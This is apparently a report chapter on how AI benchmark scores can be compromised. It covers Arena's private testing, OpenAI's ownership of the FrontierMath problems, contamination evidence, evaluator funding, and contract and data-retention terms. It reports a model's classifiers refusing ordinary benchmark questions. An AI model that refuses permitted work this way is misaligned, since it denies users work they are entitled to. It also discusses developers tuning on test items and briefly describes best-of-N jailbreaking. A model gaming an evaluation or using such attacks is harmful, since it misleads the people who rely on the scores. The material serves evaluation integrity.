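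The larger figures come from versions whose true scores differ. If those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's formula would give a gain of about 56 points. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, that this confuses lucky scores with better models, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about nine-tenths of the gain would indeed come from real differences and a tenth from luck.

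But "better" here means better at winning votes on Arena, and the model that wins more votes is not always the better product, as Meta's customised model shows. A developer that tests 27 versions also has more chances to find one that wins votes than a developer that tests only one. Arena's objection therefore answers the claim that the scores are mostly luck, but not the complaint about unequal opportunities.

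Arena also argues that any excess in a score due to luck shrinks over time, because a released model keeps collecting votes on new prompts. If 3,000 new votes are added to the original 3,000, roughly half the excess remains. A score on a fixed private test set gets no such correction unless the evaluator writes new items.

In response to the training experiment, Arena said that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation is across existing models, and a model trained to do well on ArenaHard may not gain as much on Arena's own leaderboard, so the effect there remains uncertain.

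Some of the rules have since changed. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that Arena tested before release has a preliminary score until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed at launch, before the official release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from its comparisons. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

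Developers may still test many private versions, see the results and withdraw a version before release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to end withdrawals, publish every score and allow perhaps three private versions at a time.

Arena also still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models", after removing personal and sensitive information. An earlier version of its policy, published under the site's former name as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current policy doesn't mention this limit.

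Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the site's paid evaluation service, which sells detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies, reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Evidence of training on items received through an API

There is good evidence that large commercial models have learned test items, but it concerns public tests. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recount that GPT-4 solved all ten sampled programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. OpenAI had reported no contamination on that test. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined. These models' developers could have collected the items from the web without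 receiving them from an evaluator.

There appears to be no documented case of a leading developer training on an evaluator's private items after receiving them through an API. Zhang and colleagues list API testing as one way for items to enter training data, but neither they nor Trask and colleagues give an example. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using Arena's prompts to gain an advantage, but they infer this from the value of a high ranking. Arena's policy would allow some of that use.

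The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because outsiders have little chance of finding one. Zhang and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found that only nine developers had released their training data or reported its overlap with public tests. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers, but this is unreliable, and a developer could train its model not to reveal what it has seen. Accusations can therefore remain unresolved, as happened when critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's reasoning test, and OpenAI denied it.

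Accidental training seems more likely than deliberate training. To train on the test deliberately, staff would have to find the evaluator's prompts, write or buy the missing answers, and risk a scandal if a colleague spoke up. Accidental training only requires an automatic filter to miss the prompts, and the developer might never know. It would probably raise the score less, since the model would see the questions without reliable answers and perhaps only once.

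## Settling who pays for the test and who owns it

When a developer pays for a test, the deal may give it access to the test items. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this at the time. When OpenAI announced a record score the following month, few readers knew to take the arrangement into account.

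A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single integer, and a computer marks the answer. Anyone who holds the solutions can therefore mark a model's answers as often as they like without hiring a mathematician.

### What OpenAI paid for

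Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, describes the terms of its deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch had approached several other possible funders before reaching the deal. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It received both the problem statements and the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50.

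Epoch kept the right to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, and it also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. To prevent leaks to AI companies, they signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch asked them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. Most of them reportedly believed the problems would stay private and only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But OpenAI had a right to the finished set.

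Epoch's agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many did not know this. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, had said in January that Epoch told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. Even contributors who asked may therefore not have learned that it was OpenAI.

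### The o3 score and the disclosure that followed

Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before 20 December, when it announced o3, its newest reasoning model. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. A reader who noticed the sentence could have thought the support was a grant or free use of OpenAI's models.

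The rest came out in January 2025, after a critical post on an internet forum. Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the material.

Besiroglu pointed to the holdout set as a further safeguard and described it as unseen by OpenAI, but this was wrong in two ways. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing the set. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. Epoch AI also explained that OpenAI would own these 50 problems too and would receive their statements, but not their solutions.

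So when OpenAI announced the 25.2%, nobody had a finished holdout set to check it against, and the one in preparation would hide only the answers. Hiding the answers would give some protection, because specialists would need hundreds of hours to solve 50 such problems. But a developer with a large budget could pay specialists to do it, or have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the answers the attempts agreed on.

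### What later tests found

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* puts the result at about 10%. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each problem. The two figures came from different tests, although the gap between them looked bad for OpenAI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch's result, and that the version it released used less computing than the one behind the 25%.

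Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. It lists two other possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness (the software that presents items to a model and manages its tools), and it may have tested on a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The drop from 25% to 10% is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. If anything, the lower score suggests that the model had not memorised most of the solutions, because it would then have scored far above 10%. To rule out a smaller benefit, Epoch would need to compare the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

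Epoch has made that comparison for later models. By then FrontierMath consisted of the original commission, called Tiers 1–3, and 50 harder problems called Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch had published a few problems as samples, leaving 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 statements in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

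| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if it had learned some of them. On Tier 4, both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the problems OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was fitted to the problems OpenAI had seen. That conclusion is fair, but the withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could mask a modest benefit from exposure.

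The 20 withheld problems have also reached OpenAI's computers. The API kept timing out when Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, so Epoch's staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website.

The current version dates from June 2026, when Epoch corrected faults in many of the problems. It has 338 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. The counts in the table are for the previous version, so they may no longer be exact.

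OpenAI's access has not kept its rivals from doing well. When Epoch released the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on both parts, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI later took the lead on Tier 4. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released later in 2026, reports a score of 97.6%, which would match 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. If that is the basis for the score, the model missed at most one of the problems Epoch still withholds, and access to the other solutions cannot explain a score that high. OpenAI's access was a more serious worry in December 2024, when o3 led every other model by a few dozen solved problems.

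### Was it a reasonable deal?

Epoch had a good reason to take the money. Its job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not counting the cost of checking them and building the software to run them. With OpenAI's funding, the public got a test hard enough to separate the best models for well over a year. Epoch also kept the right that mattered most to readers, to test any model and publish the score, and used it to publish a score for o3 well below the one OpenAI had advertised.

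In OpenAI's defence, Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3, and that hard, uncontaminated tests are extremely valuable to it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since a company that contaminates its own test can no longer tell whether its models are improving. Besiroglu made the same argument for Epoch. The timing also slightly supports OpenAI's account, because it announced o3 only six weeks after FrontierMath was released, though it may have received some of the problems earlier.

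The critics' best argument was that, even without cheating, a company with the problems and solutions could run every experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score. This would not break the promise that Besiroglu described. Other developers could not do the same, because only OpenAI had the files. McAleese denied that OpenAI had used the problems this way for o1 and o3, but the denial covered only those two past models, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

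The contributors had a separate complaint, that they could not decide whether to take part or what to charge without knowing who the customer was. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or charged it more than a nonprofit. Others may have joined because they wanted an independent warning of how fast AI was advancing, and would not have wanted to give a developer a target to work towards.

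It was defensible for Epoch to take OpenAI's money and give the company some access, but not to keep both facts from contributors and readers. That secrecy harmed the test even if OpenAI behaved perfectly. Epoch has accepted much of this criticism. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies access on equal terms, tell every contributor who was paying, and name the funders of every benchmark it released.

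### Other ways to pay for a test

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but gives them no rights over the test. Five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, its test of interactive reasoning, and ARC Prize had them all agree to its standard testing policy, which gives donors no privileged access to unpublished tasks and no say over what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. ARC Prize names all its donors and discloses gifts of computing or API credits as well as cash. Board members and staff must declare any shares in a lab whose models ARC Prize tests, as well as any advisory role or past or prospective job there, and they take no part in decisions about that lab.

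If OpenAI had funded FrontierMath on these terms, it would have had neither the solutions nor the power to delay the announcement of its role. But it might not have paid, because a donor to ARC Prize gets a better public test and some goodwill, while OpenAI got 300 problems that it could use whenever it liked. Having several donors also helps, because losing one of five is easier to survive than losing the only one. Donors' servers still receive unpublished tasks whenever ARC Prize tests their models.

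METR goes further and takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and it does not accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it does use a significant number of free tokens from the developers it assesses, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens can be worth a lot. ARC Prize allows up to $10,000 for a single run, so testing 20 models at that price would cost $200,000. A developer can also stop supplying free tokens or early access to a model.

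An evaluator that refuses payment may not be able to afford qualified staff unless it has wealthy donors. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that judging developers' safety arguments takes people who follow the latest research closely, and METR has to compete with the labs to hire them. Epoch can now rely on wealthy donors too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, many times what the FrontierMath problems would have cost in fees. The same funder had given Epoch $4.1 million in April 2024, but that was general support for all its research.

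A developer can also pay for an evaluation without receiving the test itself. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Epoch reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, and disclosed the payment and the network errors that had affected the run. One low score doesn't prove that money never influences an evaluator.

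Anthropic recently chose to pay an evaluator directly, hiring the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm can survive losing one customer, so it may meet the financial requirement more easily than a small nonprofit with a single contract, though it may still want more work from the same customer.

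Pooled funding would prevent a developer from rewarding an evaluator for a favorable result. Developers or governments would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer being tested would choose and pay the evaluator. The fund would also need rules on access to the test items, or its contributors might ask for them, as OpenAI did.

Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no answers to leak. Epoch publishes the problems but keeps the verifiers, which are programs that check a proposed solution. It owns the benchmark outright and will sell access to the verifiers to anyone. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026, so offering every developer the same terms may still leave one with more access than the rest. Unequal access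 matters less here, because a model that passes after thousands of attempts has still found something new. Few subjects allow this design, though, and nobody could write a verifier for the virologist's failed cell culture, for example.

### Terms to settle in writing

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before work starts, when the developer wants the test and has not yet received any of it, so both sides should sign the terms before anyone writes a test item.

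The evaluator should own the items and let the developer use them only for purposes named in the contract. Ownership would have let Epoch offer Google or Anthropic the same access as OpenAI, publish problems that were no longer useful, and end OpenAI's access if OpenAI broke their agreement. OpenAI might have offered less money for a licence than for ownership. If a developer insists on owning the items, the evaluator should at least secure a permanent right to test any model with them. It should also check that any ban on sharing the items still lets it send them to other developers' APIs, which it must do to test rival models.

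"Access" is too vague a word for a contract. The developer might receive any of the following:

- the statements of the problems;
- the final answers, which let it mark a model's attempts automatically;
- the worked solutions, which also teach the method;
- the software that marks the answers;
- the result on each item, which tells it where to concentrate its efforts.

For each of these, the contract should state how many items the developer will receive and how many the evaluator will hold back. The evaluator should choose the holdout items at random, so that they are about as hard as the rest, and finish them before delivering anything. If Epoch had done this, its 50 holdout problems could have been ready when OpenAI announced o3.

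Besides a finished holdout set, Epoch would have needed to test the version of o3 that scored 25% for OpenAI, with the same settings, because that version used more computing than the released one. A contract can require the developer, whenever it publishes a score on the test, to let the evaluator run the same model in the same way on the holdout items.

A ban on training should be in writing, and it should cover more than training on the items themselves. Otherwise the developer could write close variations of the items and train on those, or use the test to choose between versions of a model. A usable clause might read: "The developer will not use the items, the answers or anything derived from them to train, tune or select a model." OpenAI's verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.

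The evaluator still couldn't see whether the developer was following such a clause. But a written promise is easier to enforce legally than a spoken one, and an employee who sees a colleague break it has a specific violation to report. To keep the promise, the developer also has to tell its staff about it. If the developer objects that it is paying for the test to improve its models, the evaluator can divide the items into a practice set, which the developer may use freely, and a sealed set, which only the evaluator runs. Only scores on the sealed set should be published as independent test results.

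Epoch did get the right to publish, and without it the public might never have seen the 10% score for o3. The contract should let the evaluator publish results for any model without the developer's approval and within a fixed time. ARC Prize allows itself 30 days from the end of the test, or from the model's release if that comes later. The fee should not depend on the score, and the developer should pay most of it before the results are known so that it cannot withhold that money after a bad score.

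Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings from its work inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who accepts a condition like this should make sure the contract lists the kinds of information the developer may remove, such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The evaluator should also keep the right to tell readers that the developer removed something. A score on a private test will rarely be in any of these categories.

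Before they write anything, contributors need to know who is paying, who will own their work and which companies will see it. If Epoch had told them, it would have lost some mathematicians and might have had to pay the others more, but it would have avoided the dispute in January 2025. Readers need the same facts when the evaluator first describes the test, and again next to every score for the funder's models. For FrontierMath in early 2026, two sentences would have been enough: "OpenAI paid for this test and owns the problems. It has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237." Epoch now publishes details of this kind. Its list of funders gives the size of most large donations but not of clients' fees, so readers still cannot tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI.

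The evaluator should disclose its own investments too. Epoch, for example, discloses that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. A small holding spread over many companies gives an evaluator little reason to favour any of them, but a large stake in one developer would be a good reason not to test that developer or its rivals.

Finally, the contract has to say what happens if the developer breaks the terms. Under ARC Prize's policy, the organization investigates and may then remove the affected scores, announce the removal, and bar the offender from future testing, permanently if necessary. Epoch could have refused to publish any more scores for OpenAI's models, but it could not have taken back the problems, because OpenAI owned them. A contract can also require the developer to pay enough to replace the exposed items. For FrontierMath, the advertised fees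 suggest a payment of at least $90,000 to $300,000, plus the cost of checking the new problems.

Accidental exposure needs gentler treatment, because a developer that expects a heavy penalty has a reason not to report it. If an engineer finds test items in a training set, the evaluator wants to hear about it that week. The contract could require prompt notice of any exposure and reserve penalties for deliberate use and concealment.

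An evaluator that needs the money may not get all of this. It can give up ownership and still run a credible test if it keeps a sealed set and the right to publish. It should not agree to hide the funder's name, even for a few months, because the contributors will have finished their work by the time they learn who it was for.

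## Agreeing what the developer may keep

An evaluator that owns its test items and has banned training on them must still send them to the developer, so the contract also has to specify what the developer may store. A developer could honor a promise not to train on the virologist's question and still store it for weeks.

Zero data retention (ZDR) goes further. If the developer stores nothing once it has processed a request, nobody can read, steal or misplace the question later. The evaluator should still ask for the ban on training, because ZDR has exceptions under which the developer may keep a copy.

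### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) offers zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible API customers. Under ZDR, OpenAI does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers, and it promises that its staff cannot review them. Its default ban on training with enterprise customers' data also applies.

A footnote adds that, even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff check them by hand, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases. This wouldn't affect the virologist's item, which contains only text. If an evaluator's items include photographs, a false alarm could lead OpenAI to keep one and staff to view it, though that should be rare.

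According to OpenAI's documentation for API customers, they must apply for zero data retention (ZDR), get OpenAI's approval and accept additional requirements. Without ZDR, OpenAI may keep prompts in its misuse logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

OpenAI also offers approved customers a weaker option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. This keeps prompts and answers out of the misuse logs but does not turn off other storage. The Responses API, one of the main ways to reach OpenAI's models, saves responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns saving off in each request. Under ZDR, OpenAI turns saving off for every request, even if the customer tries to turn it on.

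ZDR does not cover some features that an evaluator might want to use. These include OpenAI's own tool for running evaluations and bulk processing, in which a customer submits a file of requests and collects the answers later. Both can store material until the customer deletes it, even on an account with ZDR. An evaluator that uses either one could therefore leave its whole test on OpenAI's servers.

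Even the features that qualify for zero data retention may store some data for a short time. OpenAI may keep encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt on the machine that ran it, for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work when prompts share the same opening. If the evaluator runs a long request in the background, OpenAI saves the response for about ten minutes so that the evaluator's software can collect it. Neither kind of storage is a serious threat to a test.

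The most troubling exception for safety evaluators is OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR. After giving written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then store prompts that its classifiers flag, which it calls Safety Retention, and staff may read them. An evaluator that sends hundreds of questions about dangerous biology could look very much like a customer engaged in such activity.

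### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic went further on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. To use either model, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the analyst firm Forrester, warned that this requirement overrode customers' existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements when they used these models, and that they could not opt out.

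The policy applies on every platform that offers the models, but the platform affects who holds the data. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the prompts stay with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If a customer buys access directly from Anthropic, Anthropic holds the prompts.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged a conversation. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or must by law keep the data longer.

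Anthropic also promised at launch not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted that promise but objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases". The objection has some merit, because 30 days is the minimum and the evaluator doesn't decide which conversations Anthropic keeps for longer.

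ARC Prize said on the same day that it had declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its policy is to require a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the tasks.

Other evaluators went ahead with testing Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, had tested it for Anthropic before the launch. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath on it, and Vals AI, which uses both public and proprietary tests, published scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some evaluators ran their tests but held back their proprietary prompts.

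Those who did test Fable 5 found that its classifiers flagged a large share of ordinary test questions. Through the API, Fable 5 refused flagged questions, though an evaluator could have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer them instead. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured a score of about 93% when Opus answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference means that Fable 5 refused more than a third of the questions. It also refused almost all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

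These refusals can affect privacy as well as scores, because Anthropic allows human review and longer storage of content that its safety systems have flagged. If the classifiers that refuse a prompt also trigger these exceptions, reviewers could read nearly every item in a private biology test, and Anthropic could keep those items beyond the usual 30 days.

ARC Prize continued to test Anthropic's models, and on 24 July it published results for Claude Opus 5, which is not on Anthropic's list of models subject to the 30-day rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores of 90.4% on the unpublished tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The obstacle in June was therefore the storage terms for the listed models.

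ARC Prize has since obtained results for that group too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize's figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, but does not give the data terms. If ARC Prize used its unpublished tasks and followed its own policy, Anthropic must have agreed to ZDR for those runs. Anthropic can make such exceptions by expressly authorising an organisation to use the models under ZDR, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

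### The argument over keeping records

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network engineer might ask either question, but the two together may point to an attack.

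Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. A developer could catch a crude version of this without storing any text, by counting the requests it blocks from each account. But a count wouldn't catch an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, and it wouldn't help with Houze's example, because neither question would be blocked. Anthropic adds that thieves sometimes use a legitimate customer's stolen credentials, and that it can detect this only by comparing new activity with earlier activity.

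In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic also expected the policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This makes it less likely that safety was a pretext for collecting data, though it does not make the stored data more secure.

The problem is different for an evaluator such as ARC Prize, which would have to trust every person and system that could reach the records for 30 days. It could not check on them or undo a leak. Anthropic's controls appear sensible, but Anthropic runs all of them. A stored ARC-AGI-3 session would also reveal more than a stored written question. The tasks are small games whose rules the model has to work out, so the record could show how a game behaves and which moves solved it.

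A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, like a 30-day retention agreement, is a promise that an evaluator can't check. ARC Prize acknowledges that its tasks may leak to a limited extent even with ZDR agreements in place. But ZDR gives much better protection against accidents. When outsiders got hold of Together AI's access token, they could download prompts because the company had stored them. The same mistake can expose the entire test if a developer honours a 30-day agreement, but exposes nothing if it honours a ZDR agreement.

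Anthropic's reasons for the rule are stronger for customers in general than for ARC Prize. ARC Prize is a known organisation, it could agree its test times in advance, and its abstract puzzles would be of no use to an attacker. An exemption would carry some risk, since anyone who stole ARC Prize's credentials would have an account with less monitoring. Anthropic could reduce that risk by limiting the exemption to one account for the few days of the run.

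A developer would find it harder to grant the same exemption to an evaluator that tests models on dangerous biology. The developer has more reason to watch this traffic, because repeated runs of the evaluator's prompts could look like a best-of-N attack, and someone who stole the account could do real harm. Yet this evaluator needs secrecy more than ARC Prize does, because its items are hazardous as well as private.

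### Monitoring without human readers

Both companies have since offered ways to look for patterns across requests without letting their own staff read the text. In OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), software examines a customer's related interactions for signs of misuse. If it finds any, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff do not see the text, even when the software has flagged it. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material.

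Under ZDR with PSP, the customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls. Under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form, and its staff cannot review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests under this second version, and it can move a ZDR customer to it for particular models after written notice. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys for text stored on its systems and that its staff would have no copy. An evaluator should confirm that this applies to its own account.

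Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. With EFS, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that the customer has to choose. If an evaluator turns on only the storage, Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to read flagged items. The evaluator should ask for all three and get written confirmation that no Anthropic employee can open the data.

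| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts | What the developer's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | The customer | The type and severity of an alert, plus flagged images as above |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, encrypted | The type and severity of an alert, plus flagged images and anything the law requires staff to review |
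| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged prompts | Flagged prompts and answers |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Conversations that approved reviewers open through the controlled process |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options | The customer | No prompts or answers, on Anthropic's account |

These systems deal with the risk that a curious or careless employee will read the test, but they don't hide the test from the developer's software. A program that looks for patterns in the prompts has to process their content, and the evaluator can't see what else that program does or whether it keeps a copy. To check that, the evaluator would need hardware guarantees, such as those an enclave provides.

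Customer-held storage also creates a new copy of the test items. Under EFS or ZDR with PSP, an evaluator that had kept its items on a single drive must also keep the prompts and answers in storage that the developer's monitoring software can reach. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that EFS customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Plain ZDR leaves fewer copies, so an evaluator that can get it should prefer it.

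An evaluator may not qualify for either system. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and law, and is introducing it in phases. Organisations must apply for access, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page with the application form, warns that applying does not guarantee it. ZDR with PSP has technical requirements that a three-person nonprofit might struggle to meet.

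In the meantime, Anthropic is offering some customers ordinary ZDR on its Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the offer is for a limited time, covers the customer's "own internal business applications", and may be changed or withdrawn. The offer clearly covers a bank summarising its own documents but might not cover a nonprofit that publishes comparisons of rival models. Such a nonprofit should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that evaluation is covered.

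### Government institutes and private safety evaluators

Government institutes also test models for dangerous capabilities. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR as outside evaluators. The entry describes additional testing of Anthropic's models but includes no terms for the evaluators' test items.

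Terms may differ from test to test partly because these institutes do more than one kind of work. The UK and US institutes have also tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic credits them with improving its security. An institute that finds a way around a safeguard will usually want to show the developer the prompt that worked, so the developer can fix the weakness. When the same institute measures how much a model knows about dangerous biology, it has good reason to keep its prompts secret.

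A contract that covers both kinds of work should therefore treat them separately. The institute could give the developer its successful attacks within days, and send the knowledge questions through a different account with stricter storage terms. If it used one account for both, engineers searching the logs for attacks might also see the knowledge questions.

SecureBio, a private evaluator, withholds its solutions and scoring information, so no log can contain them, whatever the developer's storage terms are. A log could still contain the questions.

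A written agreement about flagged prompts can also limit what the developer's reviewers see. Someone at the developer may have to confirm that an alarming series of prompts is a legitimate test, but could do so from the account name, the dates and the number of requests, without opening any test items. If those details aren't enough, the two sides can name one or two reviewers in advance, and the developer can keep them away from model training and from the team that tunes refusals.

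### Clauses to ask for

An evaluator's contract should cover seven points, although the evaluator can check only some of them.

| Clause | What to ask for | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | No stored prompts, answers or material derived from them, for every model and feature in the run | Account settings and saved responses, but not internal logs |
| Human review | No access by staff without the evaluator's consent, unless the law requires it | Access logs, if the developer shares them |
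| Flagged content | The same storage limit as for other prompts, or named reviewers and a fixed deletion date | Refusals and alerts, but not flags that the developer keeps to itself |
| Subcontractors | A list of every company that can read the prompts, with the same terms for each | Very little |
| Deletion | A date that also covers backups, debugging samples and security logs | Only storage or keys that the evaluator controls |
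| Audit | An outside auditor's right to inspect the relevant systems after the run | The systems and dates that the auditor examines |
| Changes | Written notice before any change, and the right to cancel the run | Whether the notice arrived, but not an unannounced change |

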